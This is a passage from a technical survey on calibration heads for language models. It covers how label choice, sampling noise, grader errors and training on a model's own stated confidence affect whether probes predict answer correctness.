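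Whether the two kinds of label train different heads depends on where the head reads the hidden state. A head that minimises squared error or cross-entropy learns the average label among cases with similar inputs. At the end of the question, the hidden state is the same in all ten cases, so the head learns to output 0.7 with either kind of label. After the answer, response labels push the score towards 1 for Glasgow and towards 0 for York, as far as the hidden state allows, whereas success-rate labels train the head to output 0.7 for both, which is too high for York.

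A head meant to flag individual mistakes therefore needs response labels, and its input must include the answer. Positions within the written reasoning are an intermediate case, because the reasoning often determines the answer before the model states it. Wang and colleagues' forced answers suit these positions well because they measure the success rate given the reasoning so far, which is also all the head has as input.

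The success rate is the better target when an operator has to decide something before the model answers. One use is to predict whether at least one of $k$ attempts will succeed, which happens with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that answers a question correctly with probability $p=0.3$ has a 0.997 chance of getting it right at least once in 16 attempts. But a single graded answer would be wrong 70% of the time, and an operator who then took the success rate to be 0 would predict failure for any number of attempts. Yang and colleagues measured the error of such predictions for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems. Predictions from one graded answer had a mean squared error of 0.054 for one attempt and 0.154 for 64. For a linear probe trained on success rates, the error fell from 0.047 to 0.013. The probe had less of an advantage on the harder AIME problems, and at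 four attempts it did worse than the single graded answer for two of the three models.

Another use is to divide a fixed number of attempts among many questions. If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability $p$, then after $k$ attempts, one more adds $p(1-p)^k$ to the expected number of questions solved. When $p=0.9$, the first attempt adds 0.9 and the second adds only 0.09. When $p=0.3$, they add 0.3 and 0.21, so a second attempt should go to the harder question. Planning this division requires an estimate of $p$ before the model answers, so a score that depends on a finished answer comes too late.

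The two targets also give the same head different Brier scores. If the head reads only the question, its expected score against single answers is higher by $p(1-p)$, the variance of correctness across the model's own answers. A head that predicted every success rate exactly would score 0 against success rates and as much as 0.25 against single answers, so Brier scores from papers with different targets are not comparable. But the extra term does not depend on $s$, so the same head scores best against either target in the long run, and using single answers only makes the comparison noisier. Yang and colleagues simulated this for 21 combinations of model and dataset, with one graded answer per question. In six combinations, using single answers could change which of three estimators scored best. This happened in 12.3% of simulations with gpt-oss-20b on the MATH problems.

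### Sampling noise

Nobody can observe $p$ directly. A builder samples $K$ answers, counts the right ones and divides by $K$. If the answers are independent, the count follows a binomial distribution, and the estimate $\hat p$ has mean $p$ and standard deviation

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

At $p=0.5$, the standard error is 0.16 for 10 samples, 0.09 for the 30 that Kadavath and colleagues drew, and 0.05 for 100. A builder would need about 96 answers to a question to estimate the model's success rate on it to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

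A head can learn from much rougher labels. The expected squared loss on a noisy label is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(s-\hat p)^2\right]=(s-p)^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{K}$$

and again the second term does not depend on $s$. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so its expected value with $\hat p$ is exactly its value with $p$. In both cases noise leaves the best $s$ where it was. The price is that fitting takes more data, or more averaging during training. Kadavath and colleagues used batches of 7,680 examples and mention that unusually large batches were important because the labels were noisy.

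This raises the question of how to spend a limited number of graded answers. Suppose the builder can afford $M$ answers, spread over $M/K$ questions. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of true success rates among questions that the head cannot tell apart, and $v$ the average of $p(1-p)$ over them. The variance of the average label for that group is then proportional to

$$\frac{\tau^2+v/K}{M/K}=\frac{K\tau^2+v}{M}$$

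which is smallest at $K=1$. With $\tau^2=0.05$ and $v=0.2$, ten answers to each question give 2.8 times the variance of one answer to each of ten times as many questions. So if questions are plentiful, new questions are worth more than repeated answers. Repeats make sense when questions with reliable reference answers are scarce.

Yang and colleagues trained probes for three models on trivia and school mathematics, first using labels from 100 samples per question and then using labels from 10. With 10 samples, the Brier score was better in four of the six comparisons and slightly worse in the other two.

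Noise biases the target if the builder uses a threshold to turn success rates into yes-or-no labels. For example, if the rule is that the model "knows" an answer when more than half of ten samples are right, a question with $p=0.4$ will be labelled "yes" by chance 17% of the time. Taking more samples makes this less likely, but the label still doesn't record the 0.4. The head therefore learns whether the model usually succeeds, not how often it does.

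Sampling noise in the targets also matters more in testing than in training. The term $p(1-p)/K$ inflates the measured Brier score. At $p=0.5$ with $K=10$ samples, the inflation is 0.025, which is more than the difference between many competing heads. Subtracting $\hat p(1-\hat p)/(K-1)$ for each question removes the inflation on average. The correction is the same for every head tested on those labels, so it doesn't change their ranking.

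A model's success rate on a question also depends on its sampling settings. When Yang and colleagues lowered the temperature of gpt-oss-20b from 1.0 to 0.25, its average accuracy on trivia hardly changed (65.1% and 65.7%), but its success rates on individual questions changed by a root mean square of about 0.14. The Brier score of a probe trained at the higher temperature rose from 0.103 to 0.121.

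Research on image classification had found a target that needs no sampling. A classifier's usual confidence score is the probability it gives to the class it picks. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) proposes instead the true class probability, which is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. If a classifier looking at a cat gives dog 0.6 and cat 0.3, the usual score is 0.6 and the true class probability is 0.3. The prediction must be right if the true class probability is above 0.5, and wrong if it is below one divided by the number of classes. In between, it can be either. Because the correct class is unknown when the system is in use, Corbière, Thome and colleagues trained a small network, ConfidNet, to estimate this probability from the classifier's internal features, with a squared-error loss.

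The true class probability, which is the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, is closely related to the success rate. When a language model answers a multiple-choice question at temperature 1 by picking a letter without reasoning first, the probability of the correct letter is its success rate, free of sampling noise. In open text, the probability of a correct answer is spread over many wordings and chains of reasoning, so the probability of any one correct output no longer equals the success rate, and the practical way to estimate the total is to sample.

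### What a faulty grader teaches

More samples do nothing about a grader that is wrong. Suppose it rejects right answers at rate $a$ and accepts wrong ones at rate $b$. An answer then gets the label 1 either because it is right and the grader accepts it, or because it is wrong and slips through:

$$q=(1-a)p+b(1-p)=b+(1-a-b)\,p$$

The head learns $q$, which is 0.73 when $p=0.8$, $a=0.1$ and $b=0.05$. More training data only brings its estimate closer to 0.73. The usual test does not reveal the problem, because the same grader marks the test answers. The grader will accept 73% of answers with a score of 0.73, so the measured ECE can be zero while the head is 7 points underconfident.

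Discrimination suffers too, at least on paper. If the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the head's score once we know whether the answer is right, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}}=\tfrac12+(\pi_1-\pi_0)\left(\text{AUROC}-\tfrac12\right)$$

where $\pi_1$ is the share of right answers among those the grader accepted and $\pi_0$ the share among those it rejected. In a set with 80% right answers and the error rates above, $\pi_1$ is 0.99 and $\pi_0$ is 0.30, since the few rejected answers include many good ones. A head with a true AUROC of 0.90 would then measure 0.78. Some heads with mediocre published scores may simply have had a poor grader.

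If $a$ and $b$ are known, the correction is

$$p=\frac{q-b}{1-a-b}$$

which turns 0.73 back into 0.8. To estimate the rates, someone has to check a random sample of accepted and rejected answers carefully. The correction has weak spots. It divides by $1-a-b$, so it magnifies any error in $q$, and as $a+b$ approaches 1 the labels stop carrying information. It can also return values outside the range from 0 to 1, for instance when the head gives a hopeless question a score below $b$.

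A more serious problem is that this correction assumes one pair of error rates for all answers. For example, a string match might grade dates perfectly but reject 30% of correct names, because names can be written in many ways. If the model is right 80% of the time on both, the head learns 0.80 for dates and 0.56 for names. Correcting both with the average rejection rate of 15% gives 0.94 and 0.66, so the head becomes overconfident on dates and remains underconfident on names. Estimating the rates separately for each type of answer would fix this, but the builder has to know which types matter.

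### Labels that depend on the wording

Labelling errors that vary with an answer's wording can also make a model appear to have internal knowledge. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked small language models to write the conclusion that follows from a set of logical premises. They first labelled a conclusion correct if it shared enough keywords with the reference. Probes on the hidden states seemed to predict correctness well, with an AUROC of 0.856 on kinds of problem not used in training.

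A classifier fitted to ten features of the visible text, such as length, format and completeness, reached 0.870 on the same transfer test without any access to the model. Two frontier language models also regraded the conclusions with a three-way rubric. They agreed with each other in 99–100% of cases, and the share of strictly correct conclusions fell from 15.7% to 5.5%.

Those two shares imply that at least 65% of the answers the keyword rule accepted were wrong. When only 5.5% of answers are right, accepting wrong answers at a rate of just $b=0.11$ is enough to produce an apparent accuracy of 15.7%. String matches are therefore most misleading on hard questions, where even a modest false acceptance rate lets through more wrong answers than there are right ones.

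The new labels changed which predictor looked best. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the text features scored 0.947 and 0.970 under the strict and lenient readings of the rubric, compared with 0.818 and 0.837 for the hidden states. Adding the hidden states to the text features did not help. Villuri and colleagues attribute this to the way these models fail, which is by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions that are visible in the text. Even before the model began to write, four measures of the problem's difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, transferred better than any probe.

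The false signal survived the transfer test because the same keyword rule graded the new problems. A hidden state that reflects the wording will predict the grade this rule gives on any problem. A transfer test can therefore detect a probe that has memorised particular problems, but not one that has learned the labelling rule. Changing the grader would detect the second kind.

Villuri and colleagues conclude only that this design cannot show whether the hidden states contain information about correctness. Their alternative is a task with exact labels, in which a model sees premises and a candidate conclusion and answers yes or no. The false candidates differ from the true ones by a single change of meaning. The wording still revealed some information about the label. A probe scored 0.962 overall and 0.817 without the premises, because a negated sentence often looks implausible by itself.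 In a second task, about an ant's position after a series of moves on a grid, every false position was the true endpoint of some other path. The candidate alone therefore gave no information about the label, and the probe without premises scored exactly 0.500.

The results come from small models on synthetic logic problems, where wrong answers are recognizable from the text. Larger models write complete sentences whether or not they are right, so text features probably reveal less about their accuracy. But a text-feature baseline takes almost no compute, and a study that tests a head on generated text without one leaves open whether the head detects anything beyond those features.

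### Choosing a grader

| Grader | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| String match | Almost none | Rejects other wordings; accepts answers that merely contain the string |
| Program | Low once the tests exist | Accepts faults that no test covers |
| Person | Minutes of work per answer | Slips and disagreement; needs an expert on hard questions |
| Model judge | One model call per answer | Can favour plausible answers; may share the answering model's mistakes |
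| Later event | Weeks or months of waiting | Chance decides part of each outcome |

String matching works best when the answer format leaves little room for variation. Kadavath and colleagues put ten worked examples before each trivia question, mainly so that the model would answer in a form the comparison could handle. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with less constrained answers, using the reference answer "Federal Bureau of Investigation". An exact match rejects "the FBI" and "F.B.I.", while a looser rule that looks for the letters "FBI" anywhere would accept "the CIA, not the FBI".

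Programs can grade numerical answers and code. For code, Kadavath and colleagues collected 8,000 Python functions from public repositories, each with passing tests that ran at least half of its lines. A model's version counts as right if it passes the same tests, so bugs in untested behaviour go unnoticed. For school mathematics, they graded only the final number, so a solution with two mistakes that cancel out also counts as right.

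A model judge can grade answers that are worded differently and costs a moderate amount to run, but its reliability depends on the task. With a reference answer, it only has to determine whether two phrases mean the same thing. Without one, its grades depend on what it learned about the subject in training, and a judge from the same family as the answering model may accept the errors that a head should learn to detect. High agreement between judges, such as Villuri and colleagues report, rules out random grading errors but not errors that both judges share. A person can check for shared errors by grading a few hundred random answers, which also provides the estimates of $a$ and $b$ needed for the correction.

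Sarfati and colleagues trained heads on models' forecasts about news events, using later reports of what happened as the reference and a model judge to compare each answer with the outcome. For one set of probes, they took three answers to each of 3,945 questions. Sampling more answers to the same question does not reduce the noise that comes from the event's own uncertainty. If an outcome has a 70% chance and the model predicts it in all three answers, then all three will be right or all three will be wrong. The binomial formula for sampling noise therefore does not apply, and the relevant sample size is the number of separate events. In line with this, Sarfati and colleagues resample whole questions when they compute confidence intervals.

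### Lucky guesses and long answers

A correct grade can still be misleading about what the model knows, as with the composite numbers in Kadavath and colleagues' footnote. Multiple-choice tests have a milder version of the problem. If a model knows the answer to a fraction $k$ of the questions and picks at random among $m$ options on the rest, its success rate is

$$p=k+\frac{1-k}{m}$$

If a model gets 70% of four-option questions right and guesses at random when it doesn't know, it knows 60% of the answers. This is the grader formula with $a=0$ and $b=1/m$, since a quarter of the guesses are marked correct. Whether to correct for guessing depends on what the head is for. It should report 0.7 to a user who wants to know if the chosen letter is right, but that figure is not a reliable prediction of how the model will do without the options. The 60% may also be too high, because a model that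 can rule out two options will guess right half the time.

A single right-or-wrong label works poorly for long answers. If an answer makes ten claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that it contains no errors is about 60%. With twenty claims, it is about 36%. The label then mostly measures length, and a head trained on it can do well by estimating how much the model will write. The head's single score also doesn't show the reader which claim to check.

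The label could instead be the share of claims that are correct. For these texts that share would average 0.95 at any length, but a reader who sees 0.95 beside a twenty-claim text may well take it as the chance that the text has no errors. Labelling each claim separately avoids this confusion and gives the head a specific target at each point in the text. However, it multiplies the grading work by the number of claims, and someone has to decide where one claim ends and the next begins. These difficulties are probably why most of the evidence on calibration heads comes from short answers.

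### Targets that need no grader

Because grading takes the most work, researchers have looked for labels that models can supply. One is the confidence the model states in words, and others come from repeated samples or from a larger model.

Agreement among samples is the simplest accuracy target. As the number of samples grows, agreement converges on the share of the most common answer, $\pi_{\max}$, while the success rate is the share of the right answer. These are equal only when the most common answer is right. If the model gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time, agreement is 0.8 and the success rate is at most 0.2, so the squared error is at least 0.36, and taking more samples does not reduce it. Yang and colleagues saw this with gpt-oss-20b on trivia, where increasing the number of samples from 5 to 20 worsened the Brier score from 0.127 to 0.141. In most other cases, more samples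 helped.

Qwen3-8B answers only 3.1% of SimpleQA-Verified questions correctly. On this benchmark, agreement over 20 samples had a Brier score of 0.152, against 0.031 for a probe trained on graded answers. The probe ranked the questions hardly better than chance, but it had learned from the labels how rarely the model succeeds on such questions, which agreement between samples cannot reveal.

Agreement between samples is also a poor guide to accuracy when a question has many right answers. Kadavath and colleagues estimated the entropy of a model's answers from 200 samples per question, expecting low entropy where the model knew the answer. On programming problems, entropy became a worse guide as models grew, because larger models found many different programs that worked. Answers to the composite-number question are likewise scattered but mostly right.

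Semantic entropy copes better with different wordings, because it groups the samples by meaning. If a share $\pi_g$ of them falls into group $g$, it is

$$H=-\sum_g \pi_g\log\pi_g$$

Suppose the correct answer is Glasgow. If eight of ten answers mean Glasgow and two mean York, $H=0.50$, using natural logarithms. If eight mean York and two mean Glasgow, $H$ is still 0.50, but the success rate drops from 0.8 to 0.2. $H$ depends only on the sizes of the groups, so it cannot distinguish a model that is usually right from one that usually gives the same wrong answer.

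Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained linear probes to predict from a single hidden state whether semantic entropy would be high or low. Once trained, the probes need no sampling, and training them requires no reference answers. They report that these probes transfer to new datasets better than probes trained on accuracy, and suggest that uncertainty about meaning is a property of the model itself, whereas accuracy also depends on facts outside it. This is an advantage where graded data are lacking. But the probe estimates how much the model's answers would vary, and converting that estimate into a probability of being right still requires some graded answers. Because semantic entropy measures only variation in meaning, even a perfect probe would assign the lowest possible uncertainty to a mistake the model makes every time.

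A larger model can provide a different kind of label without a grader. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) tried to separate uncertainty that comes from ignorance from uncertainty that is inherent in the text. Only one continuation of "Vänern is the largest lake in" is correct, so a model that is uncertain there lacks a fact. Many continuations of "Vänern is" are fine, so a model would be uncertain there however much it knew. To label such cases, they ran the same text through a small and a large model and looked at tokens where the small one was uncertain. If the large model's entropy was close to zero, they counted the token as knowable.

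Linear probes on LLaMA 7B predicted these labels for LLaMA 65B with an AUROC of 0.93 on Wikipedia articles written after the models' training, and 0.79 to 0.88 on code, parliamentary proceedings and question-and-answer forums. Using the small model's own entropy as the predictor gave an AUROC of only 0.54 on the Wikipedia articles, partly because the comparison was limited to tokens where that entropy fell within a narrow band. The task was easier than real use because it left out tokens on which the large model was moderately uncertain. Including them lowered accuracy from about 85% to about 75%.

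Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs neither a larger model nor training. They completed a copy of the prompt with one of the small model's candidate tokens, placed it before the original prompt, and checked whether the model then repeated that token, expecting it to do so when it lacked the relevant fact. The AUROC was around 0.7 for LLaMA 7B and close to chance for the Pythia models.

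The larger model can be confident and still be wrong. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in its knowledge add noise to the labels. Some of that noise is systematic, because models in the same family learn from largely the same text. A false claim that is common in that text can mislead the larger model too, making it confident in a wrong answer, and the token then counts as knowable. The training set also excludes errors that the smaller model makes with full confidence, because the procedure selects only tokens on which the smaller model is uncertain.

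## What happens when stated confidence is used as the target

The cheapest label of all is the confidence that the model states with its answer. It takes no reference answer, no grader and no extra samples, and it is already a number between 0 and 1. But a head trained on it learns to predict what the model will state, which is not the same as the chance that the answer is right. The argument runs as follows:

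1. A head trained with squared error or cross-entropy converges on the expected value of its target, given the features it reads.
2. If the target is stated confidence, the head converges on the expected statement.
3. Stated confidence departs from accuracy systematically, so averaging over many statements does not remove the error.
4. The head therefore inherits the model's overconfidence, and more training data only makes the copy more exact.

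### The head learns the average statement

Let $h$ be the hidden state, $c$ the stated confidence, $y$ the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) and $s$ the head's output. With squared error, the expected loss at a given hidden state is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(s-c)^2\mid h\right]=\left(s-\mathbb{E}[c\mid h]\right)^2+\mathrm{Var}(c\mid h)$$

Training can reduce only the first term, which is zero when $s=\mathbb{E}[c\mid h]$. Cross-entropy has its minimum at the same point. Replacing $c$ with $y$ in the same steps gives $s=P(y=1\mid h)$, the value a calibration head should output. Averaging noisy success rates gives the true rate, but averaging stated confidences gives only the confidence the model tends to state.

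The error in a model's stated confidence varies with the level stated, so subtracting a constant would not correct it. Sarfati and colleagues found that their forecasting model's stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below 0.5 and much too high above it. Forecasts stated at 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those stated at 0.75 were right only 44% of the time. In the small Qwen2.5 models that Ghosh and colleagues tested, 13,121 of 15,000 confidence statements given as percentages were 90% or higher, which leaves little variation for a head to learn from.

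Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.9 for each of 100 answers, and 60 are right. The hidden states divide the answers into two groups of 50, with 90% right in one group and 30% in the other. The table shows what a head would learn from each of four targets, assuming enough data.

| Target | Output for the two groups | Squared error on its own target | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
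| Statements of 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Outcomes | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Average of statement and outcome | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.195 |
| Statements of 0.6 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

The head trained on a stated confidence of 0.9 fits its target perfectly and has by far the worst Brier score. A builder who looked only at the training loss would pick it. Mixing outcomes into the target restores the ranking in this example, but the weaker group still gets a confidence of 0.6 when only 30% of its answers are right.

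The last row covers a case that might seem safe. A model that states 0.6 every time is perfectly calibrated over the 100 answers, and yet its statements still teach the head nothing about which group is which. For stated confidence to be as good a target as outcomes, calibration has to hold within every group that the hidden state can distinguish. If $P(y=1\mid h,c)=c$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[c\mid h]=\mathbb{E}\left[P(y=1\mid h,c)\mid h\right]=P(y=1\mid h)$$

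and the two targets train the same head. But a model that met this condition would already be putting everything the hidden state reveals about correctness into its statement, and nobody would need a head to improve on it.

A head can easily learn to predict stated confidence. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, Miao and Ungar fitted one set of linear probes to stated confidence and another to the success rate. On test questions, the best probes explained 85% of the variance in stated confidence and 55% of the variance in the success rate. The comparison is rough because the two sets of probes read hidden states from different prompts. Still, treating the 85% as a measure of how well a head detects errors would be seriously misleading.

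### What a stated number depends on

Stated confidence seems to partly reflect the model's readiness to commit to an answer, as well as its accuracy. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 four-option questions to four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B. Each model answered, rated its confidence in the answer in a separate step, and later saw the same questions with an option to abstain. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than rescaled token probabilities did, but in all four models it helped predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for token probability and question difficulty.

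Linear probes fitted to Gemma's hidden states just before the answer explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence but separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59. A head trained to predict stated confidence from those states would appear to have learned a lot but would be of little use for finding mistakes.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses a similar design, in which the model sees its earlier answer again and either commits to it or abstains. *Not One Belief* (2026) summarises a two-stage experiment of this kind by Kumaran. Across several models, stated confidence predicted the decision to commit better than it predicted correctness, while rescaled token probabilities tracked correctness. A head trained on stated confidence might therefore be the right tool for predicting when a model will decline to answer, rather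 than whether its answer is correct.

The wording of the request also matters, although the evidence on how much is mixed. Before comparing percentages, labels and bets, Ghosh and colleagues set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60 for treating the three as one quantity. All three pairs fell well below this, with bets correlating at −0.07 with percentages and 0.25 with labels.

Smaller changes to the prompt have smaller effects. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two nearly equivalent requests for a number between 0 and 1, using 100 questions with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, and found correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. *I-CALM* (2026) reworded its prompt for GPT-4o mini in four ways and got Brier scores of about 0.33 to 0.35. These scores are stable but poor, since a constant 0.5 would score 0.25. An average such as the Brier score can also stay the same while the numbers for individual answers change.

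*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how steady stated confidence is when the prompt changes. The robustness score (higher is steadier) was 0.986 when only the request for an answer varied, but fell to 0.913 when the request for confidence varied in its scale, key word or use of verbal phrases.

It seems most likely that large models give similar numbers when a request is paraphrased, and that changing the response format can produce something close to a different quantity, at least in small models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated confidence also depends on whose answer the model is rating, by moving identical answers between the assistant's turn and the user's. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) also cites work in which stated confidence was largely independent of the answer. A head trained on stated confidence would learn these effects, so two builders with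 the same model, questions and answers could end up with different heads because one asked for percentages and the other for labels.

### How stated confidence gets in unnoticed

Few builders would knowingly use statements as labels for correctness. Statements can still enter by less obvious routes.

| Route | What happens | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Direct labels | The builder trains the head on the stated numbers | Target |
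| Self-grading | The model judges its own answers, and its verdicts become the labels | Target |
| Filtering | The builder keeps only examples with high or consistent confidence | Mix of training examples |
| Number in the text | The model writes a confidence before the token that the head reads | Input |
| Choice of settings | The builder picks the layer or token where the head agrees best with the statements | Choice among heads |

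Self-grading resembles ordinary grading by a model judge, but the model grades its own answers without a reference answer, so its grades are another expression of its own confidence. Suppose it marks 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones as correct. On questions where it succeeds 30% of the time, it will mark $0.3\times0.95+0.7\times0.6$, or about 70%, of its answers as correct, and the head will learn about 0.70 instead of 0.30.

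Filtering can bias the training target even when every label is accurate. If, among cases with the same hidden state, the filter keeps right answers $r$ times as often as wrong ones, it multiplies the odds of success in the training set by $r$. With $r=2$, a true chance of 0.30 becomes 0.46. A filter that keeps right and wrong answers at the same rate among such cases doesn't change the target, though the head may still have few examples of hesitant answers to train on.

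Xi and colleagues found this kind of filtering effect when they selected written solutions for fine-tuning. They discarded solutions that gave several conflicting confidence numbers. Ministral-3-8B tended to reason at length and revise its confidence repeatedly when its answers were uncertain, so only about 19% of the solutions with a head score below 0.2 passed. Filtering raised the average head score from 0.636 to 0.672. Rebalancing the sample by difficulty and correctness lowered the fine-tuned model's average ECE from 0.123 to 0.105. With Qwen3-14B, the filter barely changed the average head score, and rebalancing made almost no difference.

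Using stated confidence to choose a head's settings usually does less harm than training the head on it. If every candidate head was trained on outcomes, picking the layer whose head agrees best with the model's stated confidence still gives a head trained on outcomes, though it may not be the best one available. The exception is the final temperature rescaling, because fitting the temperature to stated confidence makes the head's probabilities as inflated as the model's statements.

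Including the model's stated confidence in the text the head reads is a different problem from using it as the target, because it affects only the input. A head that reads both the internal features $h$ and the stated confidence $c$ but trains on outcomes learns $P(y=1\mid h,c)$, which is a proper estimate of accuracy. With enough data, adding $c$ cannot make the estimate worse, since the lowest achievable Brier score is the average of $\mathrm{Var}(y\mid\text{input})$, which never rises when the input contains more information. However, the builder can no longer call the head independent evidence, because it may do well by reading the model's stated confidence and correcting it.

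Kale's probes read the end of a request for confidence, so they can't show that the model represents its chance of success when nobody asks, though their estimates can still be good. In the study by Xi and colleagues, the prompt asks for confidence from the start, and about 22% of responses mention a number during the reasoning, before the token that the head reads. The York answer was one of them. The head scored it well below the 85% in the reasoning, so it was not simply copying the number. That one case is not enough to tell whether the number raised the score.

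### A controlled comparison

Xi and colleagues came close to testing the argument directly. They used two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, and four sets of short-answer factual questions: TriviaQA, EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA-Verified. Each model answered 1,000 test questions from each set ten times. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, graded the answers. The researchers checked 700 of the graded answers by hand and found too few errors to affect the comparison. Qwen3-14B got 73% of TriviaQA answers right, against 44% on NQ-open, 27% on EntityQuestions and 7% on SimpleQA-Verified. The researchers trained the head only on other TriviaQA questions.

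The comparison uses "students", which are copies of Qwen3-14B's base version fine-tuned to write an answer with a confidence number. Their training solutions were sampled and filtered in the same way, and only the confidence target differed. One student trained on the head's scores, and another on the original model's stated confidence. The table sorts the TriviaQA test questions into tenths by the original model's stated confidence and shows averages for five of the tenths.

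| Tenth | Original statement | Share right | Head | Student taught head scores | Student taught statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.675 | 0.141 | 0.191 | 0.295 | 0.756 |
| Second | 0.803 | 0.331 | 0.337 | 0.424 | 0.817 |
| Fourth | 0.907 | 0.546 | 0.601 | 0.645 | 0.906 |
| Sixth | 0.952 | 0.916 | 0.900 | 0.904 | 0.945 |
| Highest | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.986 | 0.992 | 0.972 |

In the top half, the two targets are nearly the same, and so are the two students' confidence estimates. Both pairs differ where the original model was overconfident. On the quarter of questions where the original model's stated confidence most exceeded the head's scores, the student trained on head scores differed from those scores by 0.16 on average, while the student trained on stated confidence differed by 0.59. The original model's stated confidence differed by 0.575, so the student trained on it had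 reproduced it almost exactly.

Measuring distance from the head favors a student that was trained on the head's estimates. Comparing confidence with the share of right answers is fairer, and it leads to the same conclusion. In the lowest tenth, where 14% of answers were right, the student trained on stated confidence gave an average confidence of 0.756, compared with the original 0.675. In the highest tenth, its average was slightly lower than the original. We would expect a predictor of the average stated confidence to pull the extremes toward the middle in this way.

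Calibration error shows the same pattern. In a separate ablation, training on solutions that kept their original confidence numbers produced an ECE of 0.159 on TriviaQA and 0.522 on the other three sets, hardly better than the original model's 0.178 and 0.542. Replacing those numbers with head scores reduced ECE to 0.024 and 0.113, and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The students are whole language models that generate a number as text, so this is not quite an experiment on heads. But they were trained with cross-entropy, as most heads are, and had far more capacity than a head to find any signal of correctness that the stated confidence contained but the original model failed to express.

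### Can rescaling rescue the statements?

Stated confidence can be informative even when it is too high. Qwen3-14B's stated confidence on TriviaQA has an AUROC of 0.825, so a head trained on it would have some ability to rank answers, and an isotonic map could then correct the scale. This works on TriviaQA, where Xi and colleagues used such a map to reach an ECE of 0.013, slightly better than the head's 0.015.

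Fitting the correction map requires graded answers, which the builder could instead use directly as targets. A non-decreasing map also cannot improve the ranking. After rescaling, the AUROC was still 0.825, compared with 0.948 for the head, and the Brier score was 0.128, compared with 0.081. A low ECE can also hide the fact that rescaled stated confidence never goes above 0.50, which Ghosh and colleagues found in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set where they could compare all their signals.

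The map also transferred poorly, with an average ECE of 0.274 on the other three sets. Platt scaling did no better, at 0.294, and the ECE of Ministral-3-8B's isotonic map rose from 0.020 on TriviaQA to 0.316 elsewhere. A change in accuracy alone can cause errors of this size, because a map from statements to probabilities depends on the accuracy of its training set. The odds of a right answer were 2.7 to 1 on TriviaQA and about 0.07 to 1 on SimpleQA-Verified, a 38-fold difference. If the distribution of statements for right answers was the same on both sets, and likewise for wrong answers, a statement that the map converts to 0.9 on TriviaQA should become 0.19 on SimpleQA-Verified. The map would still output 0.9, because its only input is the statement, which doesn't indicate the kind of question.

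The student trained on unaltered confidence statements shows little sign of ranking answers better than the statements themselves. Its AUROC was 0.814 on TriviaQA and 0.723 elsewhere, against 0.825 and 0.715 for the original statements. Training on statements could in principle improve ranking by removing noise, because a single statement varies from one sample to the next and a head that outputs the average could rank answers better than any one statement does.

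Rescaling the model's stated confidence may still make sense with only a few dozen graded answers or no access to hidden states, because fitting two constants takes far less data than training a head with thousands of weights. With more graded answers, a builder can add the stated confidence as an input to the head and keep outcomes as the target.

### Checks for a builder

The most direct check for whether a head merely reproduces stated confidence uses wrong answers that the model rated at 0.9 or more and right answers that it rated below 0.7. Stated confidence has an AUROC of 0 on this set by construction, and a head that reproduces it will also score close to 0. A head with other information should do clearly better, although even a good one will score lower than usual because the set contains the cases that misled the model. This set can't test calibration because its answers were selected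 by outcome. A calibration test can instead use every answer whose stated confidence falls in a narrow band, such as 0.90 to 0.95, and compare the head's scores with accuracy inside the band.

Another option is to deliberately train a second head on the model's stated confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses the same hidden states from 3,000 trivia questions to fit a logistic regression for correctness and a ridge regression for stated confidence. A builder can then enter both heads' scores into a small regression that predicts whether answers to held-out questions are correct. If adding the correctness head's score doesn't improve on the predictions from the stated-confidence head alone, the correctness head has probably learned to predict stated confidence.

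Varying the wording of the confidence request is easy, but the answer has to stay fixed. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* points out that studies that change the prompt usually change the answer too, which mixes the effect of the wording with the effect of the new answer. If the request comes after the token that the head reads, the head's score cannot depend on it, so any change in the score indicates a bug. If the request comes earlier, some change is normal. But if the score rises and falls with the stated confidence across wordings, the head is relying on whatever produces the stated confidence.

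When an answer's reasoning includes a confidence number, the builder can change it, say from 85 to 40, run the model on the edited text and measure how much the head's score changes. Reporting results separately for answers without such a number also helps.

Some leaks are programming errors. Ghosh and colleagues meant to record hidden states at the end of the prompt, but an early version of their code kept recording while the model wrote its answer. They fixed it and added an automatic test. As a control, they also ran a probe on the token embedding, the vector at the last prompt token before any layer has processed the question. This probe should do no better than chance, so they dropped one combination of model and question set where it reached an AUROC of 0.634. They also corrected a mistake that leaked outcomes into the stated confidence. They had first converted each verbal label to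 a number using the accuracy of the answers that carried it, which would have made the labels look well calibrated whatever the model meant by them. They replaced those values with a fixed scale.

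## Whether accuracy and stated confidence are separate inside the model

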